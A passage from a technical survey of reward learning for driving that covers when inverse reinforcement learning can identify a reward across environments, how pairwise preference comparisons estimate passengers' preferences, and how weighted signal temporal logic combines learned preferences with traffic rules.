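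The environments therefore have to differ in how the driver's actions affect what happens next. On a wet road the same brake pressure slows the car less, a heavier car responds more slowly, and in dense traffic a gap may close before the driver reaches it. Changing only the view through the windscreen doesn't help identify the reward. In theory, observing the driver under two different discount factors can also identify it, but nobody can set a driver's discount factor.

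Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts, however varied, can identify the full reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. This gap is harmless for planning, because no plan can change the weather.

They also give a weaker condition, under which a reward is safe to use in a third environment if recordings from there would reveal nothing more about it. In a grid world with changing winds, the reward could not be fully recovered, but after four experts, a fifth added no information about it. A policy computed from the recovered reward was also optimal under a new wind distribution.

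Restricting the reward to known features also makes it easier to identify. In a model of a company's investment decisions, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward fully. Once they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, they could identify it exactly from two environments.

### How different is different enough?

A rank condition only shows whether the weights can be identified, and knowing that they can is of little use by itself when data are finite. Suppose an engineer has data from the tight-gap road and can add data from either the road with the empty lane or a third road. On the third road, closeness risk falls by 0.5 for each unit of lost speed, compared with 0.6 on the tight-gap road. Adding either one identifies both weights in principle.

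Now let the recordings determine the combination of weights on each road with a standard error of 0.1. Adding the empty lane gives a closeness weight of −1 ± 0.24. With the near-copy, the engineer has to subtract two almost equal quantities,

$$(w_1 - 0.6\,w_2) - (w_1 - 0.5\,w_2) = -0.1\,w_2,$$

and dividing by 0.1 multiplies the error by ten. The result is −1 ± 1.4, which doesn't even establish that the driver dislikes being close to other cars.

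Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. Each environment has a set of directions in which the reward can change without changing behaviour. On the tight-gap road that direction is (0.6, 1), and on the empty-lane road it is (0, 1), so the angle between them is 31 degrees. For the near-copy it is 4.4 degrees. With unrestricted rewards there are many such directions and as many angles, called principal angles. The smallest is always zero, because a constant is undetectable everywhere, so the second smallest is the one that matters. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, its loss in any other environment is at most

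$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{c\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\theta_2$ is that angle and $c$ depends on the problem. Halving a small angle quadruples the bound.

They also construct a case in which the rank condition holds and transfer still fails completely. An agent earns a reward in one of two states. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on which state it reaches, and in the second they have a tiny effect. A reward with the opposite sign explains the expert's behavior perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. In a third environment, where actions determine which state the agent reaches, an agent trained on that reward avoids the state the expert prefers.

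Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a reward learned from recordings in only one environment is still guaranteed to transfer approximately to others with similar dynamics, provided the largest principal angle is small. A reward learned in one saloon car should then work in a slightly heavier one. The guarantees are of little numerical use, though, because for the usual noise model $1/c$ contains a factor of $|A|^{2+1/(1-\gamma)}$, which is already about 244 million with five actions and a discount factor of 0.9. These are worst-case bounds, and the paper leaves open how far they can be tightened. Its grid-world test used experts facing a north wind and an east wind. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the learned reward carried over better to a south wind.

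All of this requires the reward to stay the same, which is doubtful for some driving features. Most people leave a longer gap in the rain. If the closeness feature depends only on distance, a fit that combines dry and wet roads has to account for the longer gap some other way, possibly by distorting the other weights. A feature based on stopping distance could let one weight cover both conditions. But if rain makes a driver nervous, the driver's reward is different in the wet, and modelling the tyres more accurately won't remove that difference.

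### Choosing the conditions actively

If the researcher can choose the conditions, some choices reveal much more than others. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that a learner who can set up any environment needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, but no experimenter can control traffic that freely.

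Villin and colleagues, whose saving in demonstrations came up earlier, assume a fixed list of available environments. Their method has two phases. In the first, the learner cycles through the list, requests demonstrations in each environment and fits the weights to everything collected so far. These early estimates are too poor to guide the choice of conditions. In the second phase, the learner computes an information gain for each environment,

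$$g(P) = \lambda_{\max}\!\left(H^{-1/2}\,C_P\,H^{-1/2}\right),$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the log-likelihood accumulated so far, $C_P$ is the curvature that one more demonstration in environment $P$ would add, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The gain is large if $P$ is informative about a combination of weights that earlier demonstrations left vague. The learner requests the next demonstration where the gain is largest, refits and repeats.

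After ten choices on each, the tight-gap road and the empty-lane road both have a gain of 0.10. The near-copy of the tight-gap road has a gain of 0.07, even though nobody has driven on it. Repeating a familiar road can therefore be more useful than trying a new one.

After $n$ demonstrations, the loss in the worst environment on the list is of the order of

$$\frac{d_*\,d}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of weights that the listed environments can jointly identify and $d_*$ is the effective dimension. The length of the list affects only the first phase. For environments outside it there is an additional error that more demonstrations can't reduce, from combinations of weights that matter there and that no listed environment reveals.

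The guarantee assumes known features, a linear reward and a known noise level. Assuming the wrong noise level adds an error proportional to how suboptimal the expert looks under that assumption.

The claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from 100 small simulated mazes with three goals. Actively choosing mazes from the start took 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that cycling through them reached with 100. However, that version skips the first phase, on which the guarantee depends. The full method caught up with it after about 60 demonstrations. The active rule often picked mazes in which no goal was reachable. The expert moved at random there, which showed that all the squares without a goal were equally good. The driving equivalent might be a traffic jam in which every lane moves at the same speed, so a driver who changes lanes isn't doing it to save time.

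### Learned rewards against copied policies

Villin and colleagues also compared their method with copied policies on 1,000 randomly generated environments that none of the methods had seen, each with 20 states and five actions. Every method had 100 demonstrations. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for training lists whose environments differed from each other evenly or unevenly.

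| Method | Training environments | Even list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, active from the start | Several | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, both phases | Several | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, cycling only | Several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Policy trained to cope with varied dynamics | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Copied policy | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |

IRL in a single environment did worse than copying in both columns. The learned reward had an advantage only when the demonstrations came from several environments, although the usual argument for IRL is that a reward transfers where a policy doesn't. On the uneven list, cycling through several environments barely beat a policy copied from one. Active choice helped most there, because a few unusual environments held information that the rest lacked. On the even list, active choice was only slightly better than cycling. When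 all the training environments revealed the same thing about the reward, the methods performed about equally well on them.

None of these experiments involved driving, and the experts were programs that followed the assumed model of choice exactly.

### What a carmaker could vary

Villin and colleagues mention driving simulators as a natural setting, because changing simulated road conditions costs much less than a skilled driver's time. A simulator can alter tyre grip, the car's mass, traffic density and how often other drivers give way. It can't make a crash dangerous, so the penalty learned there for driving close to other cars may be too small for real roads.

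On a test track, a carmaker could wet the surface, load the boot or change how sharply the pedals respond, and hire people to drive the surrounding cars. On public roads, it can only select from the trips people happen to make, such as those in rain, with a trailer or in rush hour. Rolland and colleagues point out that one expert in a changing environment can replace several experts, provided the expert adapts to the changes. Someone who drives the same car all year gets some of this variety from the seasons.

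Drivers need time to adapt, which limits how quickly an experiment can move between conditions. A person who gets into a loaded van will brake too late for a while, out of habit. The fit assumes that the driver knows the van's dynamics, so it would infer a preference for hard stops from the late braking. The researcher should let the driver practise first and discard the practice recordings. It would also make sense to run the rank or angle calculation on the planned conditions beforehand, with the same features as the fit, because two kinds of wet asphalt might be as hard to tell apart as the tight-gap road and its near-copy.

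### Separating reward from dynamics in one environment

Adversarial IRL attempts to learn a transferable reward without a second environment. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, who introduced it in 2018, build the network that tells the expert's steps from the learner's out of two parts,

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s).$$

For a noisily rational expert in an environment without randomness, the log-probability of a step is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. After successful training, $f$ should equal this log-probability, with $g$ matching the reward $r$ and $h$ matching the value $V$. The engineer keeps $g$ and discards $h$, because $V$ depends on the dynamics.

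This works only if the reward depends on the state alone. That is awkward for driving, because discomfort depends on what the driver does with the pedals, unless the state includes the car's acceleration. Cao and colleagues show that the assumption is open to a check. If it is true, some function $V$ must satisfy

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a_0 \mid s)} = \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_a[V(S')] - \mathbb{E}_{a_0}[V(S')]\right)$$

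for every state and action, with $a_0$ any fixed action. There are usually far more equations than unknowns, so a driver with a different kind of reward will usually fail the test.

Chains of links must also connect all the states, where two states are linked if the driver can reach both in one step from the same state. If a toll booth leads only onto a bridge, and the bridge can be reached only through the booth, then adding $c$ to the reward for the booth and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from the reward for the bridge does not change the driver's route. A learned reward may therefore assign the toll's penalty to the bridge, and a navigation system that uses this reward would avoid free bridges in another city.

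Cao and colleagues criticise the original conditions for not stating precisely which actions must be available. A driver with only one possible action reveals nothing about their preferences, however well linked the states are. Cao and colleagues prove that linking is necessary and sufficient when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, they also require each state to have at least as many sufficiently different actions as possible next states.

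Results in practice have been discouraging too. In the maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues described earlier, new learners trained on finished adversarial rewards did badly even in the maze where those rewards were learned.

### Averaging over every compatible reward

An engineer with no further data still has to choose a reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose averaging over all compatible rewards as a compromise between picking one arbitrarily and guarding against the worst, as their robust rule does. Total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy that does best on average over a set of rewards is the best policy for the average reward, which they call the centroid.

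The set of compatible rewards is unbounded, so it needs limits before anyone can average over it. Restricting every reward to values between −1 and 1 seems neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that it can favour some policies over others before any data arrive. They limit the values and the advantages of actions instead, in a way that gives every policy the same weight. After rescaling, the centroid for a noisily rational driver is

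$$\bar R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

and for an optimal driver it is 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for everything else there. An engineer can estimate it by counting, without knowing the dynamics.

The first formula is Rawat and Rust's extreme case, a reward that reproduces the driving but omits the reasons for it, because averaging over every possible reason for an action leaves only the action. Planning with the centroid tended to repeat the expert's key presses in simulations on a small grid where the arrow keys worked in reverse.

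For the driver behind the slow car, the centroid reward is 0.7 higher for changing lane than for staying. If the state description omits left-lane traffic, the difference is still 0.7 when that lane is empty, so the predicted probability of a lane change is 0.67 for every driver. If the description includes left-lane traffic, the empty lane is a new state, and Lazzati and Metelli's estimate gives every action there the same reward. The method is a principled default for someone who knows nothing about the driver's motives, but an engineer with a few trustworthy features would do better to average over a plausible range of weights for those features.

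### Tests on real roads

Evidence from real traffic is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' roundabout study, moving to a new layout hurt performance much more in free driving than in merging. This may be because merging depends mostly on the other car, which behaves similarly at any roundabout, while free driving depends on the bends. The study compared reward-learning methods only with each other, so it can't show whether a copied policy would have lost more performance on the new layout. In the Google Maps study, a reward learned in one region did worse in others.

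Traffic rules differ between countries, as do roads and driving habits. A reward fitted to German drivers without a feature for Germany's keep-right rule would probably favor the right lane for its own sake. In Britain, where the right lane is for overtaking, the same reward would keep a car in the wrong lane.

A researcher could test transfer directly by fitting one reward to the German highD recordings and another to the Los Angeles NGSIM recordings, using the same features, and then testing both on unseen Los Angeles drivers. The difference between the two rewards' errors measures how much error the change of country adds. Comparing a policy copied from the German drivers with one copied from the Los Angeles drivers would give the same measure for copying. The scenes should have similar traffic density, since otherwise the test would confuse a change of country with a change from flowing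 to crowded traffic. If the move adds less error to the German reward than to the German policy, that supports the claim that IRL learned something about drivers that holds beyond the road where it was fitted.

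## Asking people to compare drives instead of demonstrating them

Even a reward that carries over to every road describes only how someone drives, and that person may want a self-driving car to drive differently. Researchers can instead show people pairs of drives and ask which they would rather ride in.

### How people drive and how they want to be driven

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested 15 students in a driving simulator. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile course. In the second, they rode as passengers through four tests taken from the course: two lane changes forced by a slow car ahead, a left turn at traffic lights and a right turn on green. Each test came in four styles in random order: the student's own recorded driving, an aggressive style, a defensive style and another participant's driving. The researchers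 didn't tell the students that one style was their own, and they changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that quirks of the simulator wouldn't reveal it.

Nine of the 15 students preferred another style to their own in at least one test. On a score based on measures such as following distance and speed at the junction, the styles they preferred were on average more defensive than their own ($p = 0.012$). The difference was significant in only two of the four tests, the harder lane change and the left turn. In the easier lane change, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving, because several had left more room than the defensive car did.

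In each test, between 80% and 93% of students preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. Guessing at random among the four styles would be wrong 75% of the time. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs correlated strongly with that of the style they preferred (0.86), but less with that of their actual driving (0.40). One student, riding through a replay of their own lane change, said the car had left more room than they would have.

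This is a small study of young people in a simulator that didn't move. The significance test treats each student's four tests as separate observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The students could also only pick the best of four styles, which may not have included the one they wanted.

A larger survey, Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, had similar results. In it, 352 people answered 46 questions about their own driving and what they expected of a self-driving car. Most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving, while those who trusted the technology expected a car that drove much as they did. However, the survey respondents wanted a car more cautious than they believed themselves to be, whereas Basu and colleagues' students wanted a car that matched their self-image. This may be because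 describing one's driving in a questionnaire is a different task from recognising it from the passenger seat.

If the gap is real, a car using a perfectly recovered reward can still drive in a way its passenger dislikes. Suppose the person behind the slow car has weights of (−2, −1) on lost speed and closeness when driving, but (−2, −4) as a passenger. A car using the driver's reward changes lane. For the passenger, that is the worst of the three options, with a reward of −2.2, compared with −2.0 for staying and −1.9 for dropping back. More recordings or a second road would only make the estimate of the driver's reward more precise.

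The driver's reward is still the right one for predicting what other people on the road will do. Sadigh (2017) points out in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* that a reward learned from comparisons may differ from the one a person acts on.

### From answers to weights

When a person compares drives $A$ and $B$, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952 gives the probability that they prefer $A$ as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w^\top (f(A) - f(B))}}.$$

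This is the maximum entropy formula with only two candidate trajectories. The partition function has two terms, so nobody has to approximate it.

The cautious, indifferent and risk-seeking drivers from the earlier example behaved identically on the tight-gap road, but a single comparison begins to distinguish them. A person chooses between two drives with the same lost speed, one with a closeness risk of 0.9 and the other with 0.1. Assume the three sets of weights are equally likely beforehand. If the person prefers the drive with the lower risk, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each set by the probability of that answer under those weights, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

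| Weights | Before | Probability of preferring the roomier drive | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (−2, −1) | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Indifferent to risk (−1.4, 0) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Risk-seeking (0, 2.33) | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Fitting by gradient steps works similarly. The gradient for one answer is $(1-P)\,(f(A)-f(B))$, where $A$ is the preferred drive. Starting from (−2, −1), a full step moves the closeness weight to −1.25 and leaves the other weight unchanged, whereas the recorded lane change in the first example moved both.

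### Choosing the next question

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) use an algorithm to design the pairs of drives that people compare. It constructs both trajectories from scratch, within the limits of the car's dynamics and with other vehicles present, and looks for the pair for which a person's answer should rule out the largest volume of possible reward weights. In simulated driving, this method reached the desired reward faster than choosing questions passively or choosing them from ready-made drives. When Sadigh and colleagues tried it with volunteers, the learned rewards were similar from person to person, perhaps because the volunteers had similar tastes or because there were too few features to express their differences.

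The choice of criterion matters. Let $q$ be the probability of the answer "A", averaged over the weights still in play. That answer leaves a share $q$ of the volume and removes $1-q$, and the answer "B" does the reverse, so the expected share removed is $2q(1-q)$. Information gain is a different criterion,

$$H(q) - \sum_i p_i\,H(P_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the current probability of the weights $w_i$, $P_i$ is the probability of "A" under them, and $H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ measures in bits how uncertain an answer is. For the three drivers, the two criteria give these scores.

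| Question | Expected share removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical drives | 0.50 | 0 |
| Change lane or stay, tight gap | 0.44 | 0 |
| Same lost speed, closeness differs by 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Same lost speed, closeness differs by 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

With Bradley-Terry probabilities, a question about two identical drives gets the highest removal score, even though the answer reveals nothing about the driver's preferences. Either answer has a 50% probability under every hypothesis, so it halves all their weights and leaves their relative weights unchanged. Choosing by information gain instead selects the last question, where the three drivers disagree most.

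Each answer gives little information, even to a good question. By the formula from the discussion of data, estimating the cautious person's closeness weight to within 0.2 takes about 180 answers to that last question, and to within 0.5 about 30. At half a minute per pair, estimating this one weight to within 0.2 takes about an hour and a half.

Richer answers reduce this burden. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) replaces the strict choice with a slider that also lets people show how strongly they prefer one drive, and reports better learning in a driving simulation. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds questions about the features. In a laboratory study on driving style, participants preferred the car whose reward was learned from these richer questions to one trained on comparisons alone.

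### Which difficulties comparisons remove

Comparisons avoid several problems with recorded driving. The researcher knows which alternatives the person considered, because the person just watched them. Unresponsive simulated traffic doesn't distort the fit as it does in IRL, because the person judges the drive they see, however unrealistic it is. The researcher also doesn't need to assume how far ahead the person plans when driving, because the person doesn't plan the drives they compare.

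The researcher can also vary features independently, which traffic seldom allows, and show drives that the person could not or would not perform. Sadigh and colleagues mention aggressive manoeuvres, which many people find hard to demonstrate, and near-misses are another example. Recordings of good drivers can't show whether a dangerous gap is 12 or 80 units worse than waiting. A single comparison between the two can't either, because people would nearly always choose waiting. But the researcher can pair the near-miss with longer and longer delays until the answers split evenly. The delay at that point measures how bad the person considers the near-miss, provided that watching one on a screen is frightening enough.

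Some ambiguity remains. The curvature that one pair contributes is

$$P(1-P)\,(f(A)-f(B))(f(A)-f(B))^\top,$$

which is nonzero in only one direction, so six weights need pairs that differ in at least six independent ways. The same check on the smallest eigenvalue that works for road scenes works for a planned questionnaire.

A missing feature distorts the inferred preferences as much with comparisons as with demonstrations. Some of the students in Basu and colleagues' study considered aspects of the driving that the researchers hadn't measured. A model fitted to their answers would attribute those choices to whichever listed feature happened to differ between the drives. Large weights may still mean either strong preferences or consistent answers, though asking about the same pair twice gives some idea of a person's consistency.

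Comparisons also change how mistakes can be confused with preferences. Someone who follows too closely because they misjudge stopping distances no longer adds that error to the data by driving, but they may misjudge the same distances when watching. Hard braking also looks harmless on a motionless screen because viewers can't feel it. In Basu and colleagues' study, one student who had reported enjoying the feeling of acceleration complained that the simulator lacked it.

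### Starting from demonstrations

Demonstrations and comparisons can be combined by multiplying their likelihoods,

$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \propto p(w)\,\prod_i p(\xi_i \mid w)\,\prod_j P(\text{answer}_j \mid w).$$

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced DemPref, which uses demonstrations to get a rough estimate of the reward weights and then refines it with actively chosen comparisons. As *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) explains, a demonstration contains a lot of information but is noisy and may give no information about some parts of the reward, while a comparison can target those parts. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) includes a theorem that it is most efficient to collect demonstrations first and active comparisons second.

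On the tight-gap road, learning both of the cautious driver's weights to within ±0.2 from comparisons alone would take about 500 answers on lost speed, if the drives differ by 0.5, and 180 on closeness. Plentiful recordings from the road already establish that $w_1 - 0.6\,w_2 = -1.4$, so the 180 answers on closeness also determine the lost-speed weight, to within ±0.12, and the 500 answers on lost speed are unnecessary.

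This arithmetic assumes that a person has the same reward as a driver and as a passenger, which Basu and colleagues' results call into question. Suppose the recordings give a closeness weight of −1 ± 0.1 and the same person's answers give −3 ± 0.5. Multiplying the likelihoods weights each estimate by its precision, so the combined estimate is −1.08 and the passenger's answers barely affect how the car drives. To avoid this, an engineer could widen the error bars on the demonstrations before combining, or let the passenger's weights differ from the driver's by an amount estimated from the comparisons.

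Comparisons can also test a reward learned from demonstrations. If the learned reward rates $B$ above $A$ by 0.3 and the person still prefers $A$, the reward is wrong about the difference by more than 0.3. Sadigh asked 100 comparison questions to estimate how large these errors tend to be. Sadigh then calculated how wrong a reward could be before a self-driving car that used it to predict another driver might collide with that driver. The limit was 0.11 in a lane change and 0.025 at an intersection. The answers suggested allowing for errors of 0.1, which is within the limit for the lane change but not for the intersection. That allowance comes from a quantile of the estimated errors, so larger errors remain possible.

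### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

An engineer who sets weights by hand can use comparisons as a score. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, study a measure of how well a reward's ranking of drives agrees with a person's. Without ties, it is

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{disagreements}}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

A value of 1 means the reward ranks every pair as the person does, and −1 means it ranks every pair in the opposite order. A reward that agrees on 126 of 148 pairs scores 0.70.

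Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. One of the researchers had supplied the preferences by comparing 148 pairs of clips. All participants could see the total reward their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five ($p = 0.042$). The six also reported about 30% less mental workload.

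Individual results were uneven. Among the participants who worked without the coefficient, four wrote rewards that never produced a landing on the pad, and the fifth wrote one that did 99% of the time. One of the four failed rewards had a coefficient of 0.68, while a participant in the other group reached a 100% success rate with 0.62. A reward that ranks existing clips well can therefore still produce an agent that behaves badly, so one still has to run the agent to check.

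Tuning by hand took participants dozens of attempts, so Muslimani and colleagues also fit weights automatically. Their method, Soft-TAC, maximises the average of

$$y\,\tanh\big(\alpha\,[R(A) - R(B)]\big),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person prefers $A$ and −1 if they prefer $B$, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the score responds to differences in reward. It differs from a Bradley-Terry fit mainly in how it treats answers that contradict the current weights. If the reward favours the wrong drive by 5 units, that answer pulls on the Bradley-Terry fit with 99% of the greatest possible force. With $\alpha = 1$, its pull on Soft-TAC is about 0.02% of the maximum. A few mistaken answers can therefore hold back a Bradley-Terry fit while hardly affecting Soft-TAC, but Soft-TAC may also disregard a sincere preference that the features fail to capture.

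They tested both in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, training agents to drive all 552 of its cars on one circuit. For a fast style, they learned the weight on progress along the track from 1,429 pairs labelled automatically by lap time. For aggressive and timid styles, they learned the weights on overtaking and collisions from 118 pairs, based on experts' rankings of race videos from most aggressive to most timid. They left all other weights at their default values.

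| Style and measure | Default reward | Bradley-Terry | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: weight on progress | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Fast: lap time (s) | 276.0 | 277.7 | 270.7 |
| Fast: incomplete laps | 5.0 | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| Aggressive: weight on overtaking | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Aggressive: collision penalty | 0.5 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Timid: weight on overtaking | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Timid: collision penalty | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

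The aggressive Soft-TAC agents collided and left the track more often than the default agents, but they didn't make significantly more overtaking attempts or finish in better positions. The timid agents collided less often than the default agents, left the track less often, made fewer overtaking attempts and finished further back.

These results show that a few comparisons can produce clearly different driving styles. They are weaker evidence about preferences, because the experts judged how aggressive a drive was and not whether they would enjoy it. The size of a Soft-TAC weight is also hard to interpret. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, with error-free answers and very large $\alpha$, every reward that ranks all the labelled pairs correctly is equally good. If someone always prefers the roomier of two otherwise identical drives, a closeness weight of −0.1 is therefore as good as one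 of −100. To learn how many seconds a person would give up for a wider gap, an engineer needs pairs that trade time against gap size, and needs to know how often the person chooses each drive as well as which one they prefer.

### Planners tuned on preferences

Recent work on driving planners often uses "preference" to mean something other than a passenger's answer to a question. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) collect recorded drives in a chosen style, such as aggressive. Their planner proposes several trajectories for each scene, and each earns a higher reward the closer it is to the recorded one, both on average and at its end point. Training then favours the proposals whose reward is above the group's average. The planner scored 93.95 on NavSim, a benchmark of driving quality, ahead of the methods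 they compare it with. But the reward measures similarity to demonstrations, so it can't correct for a difference between how people drive and how they want to be driven.

*STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bradley-Terry formula to model the probability that one action is more aggressive than another. To save labour, it makes these comparisons with a scoring rule instead of asking people. The rule counts speed and throttle and, when another vehicle is within 20 metres, also closeness to that vehicle and deviation from the lane line. The learned scale can only be as good as that rule. Users set their own preference afterwards by moving a slider until the car drives as they like. This may suit people who can't identify their own style, because they only have to react to the car's driving. But one number can't express a preference for both fast cornering and long following distances.

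Other planners take their preference data from candidates near a recorded drive. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts only the quarter of the planner's candidates closest to the expert's trajectory into desirable and undesirable examples. The training data therefore contains no examples of driving well outside the expert's habits, even if a passenger would prefer it.

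*DriveCritic* (2025) uses pairwise preferences to train a vision-language model to pick the better of two trajectories. The first stage of training used 1,100 pairs. In test pairs that traded lane position against progress, the preferred trajectory was the human driver's in 608 of 663 cases (92%). In pairs that differed only in progress, it was the human's in 304 of 503 (60%). A method that treats every recorded drive as the best available would have been wrong in about 40% of the progress-only pairs.

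Pooled answers, like pooled driving, can hide disagreement between people. The 60% could come from people who are all nearly indifferent, or from a majority who always prefer the human drive and a minority who always prefer the other. In the second case, a planner tuned on everyone's answers would consistently disappoint the minority. Repeating some pairs with the same person distinguishes the two cases, because people who are nearly indifferent will often change their answers.

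A blind test could settle whether a personal reward is worth the extra questions. After fitting one reward to a person's own answers and another to everybody's, a researcher could let that person ride with both, in random order and without labels, as Basu and colleagues did with their four styles. If the two rewards were equally good for that person, they would prefer the personal one in at least 15 of 20 such pairs of rides only about 2% of the time.

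## Combining learned preferences with written traffic rules

A passenger may prefer a car that rolls through a stop sign to one that halts. A reward fitted to that preference would favour breaking the law. To prevent this, an engineer can write down the traffic rules and learn only how the passenger ranks drives that obey them. If the rules exclude collisions, the engineer also doesn't need to estimate how much the passenger dislikes crashes, which can't be done from recordings of careful drivers.

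### From a rule to a score

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language that can express traffic rules. Its formulas describe signals, or quantities that change over time, such as a car's speed or its distance from a line. The simplest formula is an inequality, for example that the car is at least 2 metres from a cyclist. Larger formulas join inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", or with operators about time such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

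STL also uses a number called robustness to measure how much a drive satisfies or breaks a rule. For an inequality, robustness is the margin, so if the rule is to stay at least 2 metres from the cyclist, a car 5 metres away has a margin of 3 metres. An "and" fails if either part fails, so it takes the smaller margin, and "always" takes the smallest margin over time. "Or" takes the larger margin of its parts, and "eventually" takes the largest over time. If the car's distance is 5, then 3.5, then 4 metres, the robustness of "always stay at least 2 metres away" is 1.5. A positive number means the drive obeys the rule, and a negative number means it breaks the rule.

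In the weighted form, which Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta published in 2021, each margin is first multiplied by a positive weight. Suppose a rule for stop lines has two parts: the car must halt before the line, and it must not brake harder than a set limit. The score is then

$$r = \min(w_1\, m_{\text{stop}},\; w_2\, m_{\text{comfort}}),$$

where $m_{\text{stop}}$ is the distance left to the line in metres and $m_{\text{comfort}}$ is how far the hardest braking stays below the limit, in m/s².

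| Drive | Margins (stopping, comfort) | Score, weights (1, 0.5) | Score, weights (0.4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1 | 0.4 |
| Stops past the line | (−1, 5) | −1 | −0.4 |

B scores higher than A with the first pair of weights, and A scores higher with the second. The third drive, which crosses the line, scores below zero whatever the weights, because −1 multiplied by a positive number is negative. A weighted sum, however, can rank that drive first. With weights (0.4, 1), the sums are 1.8 for A, 3.4 for B and 4.6 for the third drive, because its gentle braking outweighs the violation.

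These weights are easy to misread because, under "and", a smaller weight makes a part count for more. Drive A leaves more room before the line than drive B, and it scores higher whenever the stopping weight is smaller than the comfort weight. The score is the minimum of the weighted margins, and a small weight shrinks the stopping margin until it is that minimum. Someone who cares most about stopping room therefore gets the smaller weight on stopping. Under "or", a larger weight makes a part count for more, because the score is the maximum.

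### Eight people and two traffic rules

In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024) learned such weights for eight people aged 25 to 35, using two simulated scenes. At a stop sign, the formula requires the car to stop before the sign, stay there and never reverse. If someone is on a pedestrian crossing as the car approaches, the car must keep below a speed limit and stay behind the crossing until the person has left it. The car can either stop or slow down enough to let the pedestrian pass.

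Requiring a speed of exactly zero gives every lawful stop the same score, because the margin for "speed equals zero" is zero at best and multiplying it by a weight leaves it at zero. Karagulle and colleagues replace the condition with a yes-or-no signal whose value is plus or minus infinity. A lawful stop then gets its score from the remaining margins, and an unlawful one scores minus infinity.

For each scene they simulated 100 lawful drives and made 50 pairs, leaving out pairs whose drives were too similar for people to tell apart. They fitted weights to 35 of each person's answers, tested them on the other 15, and repeated this for ten random splits. To fit the weights, they tried 1,000 random sets and kept the one that ordered the most pairs correctly. They compared this method with a Bradley-Terry model and with a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw a curved boundary between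 preferred and rejected drives.

| Method | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Crossing, training | Crossing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL, random search | 81.2% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Weighted STL, gradient search | 80.2% | 72.4% | too slow | too slow |
| Bradley-Terry | 82.7% | 75.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 78.9% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

Eight people each answered 50 questions per scene, for a total of 400 answers. At the stop sign, the lead of 0.3 percentage points over the support vector machine is about one answer, and the lead over Bradley-Terry is about five. At the crossing, the leads are 11 or 12 answers, which is more persuasive, but Karagulle and colleagues report no significance test. Both standard methods also used generic features, namely five frequency bands of the recorded signals and the unweighted robustness. A Bradley-Terry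 model with features chosen for driving, such as hardest braking or distance from the line, might have done better.

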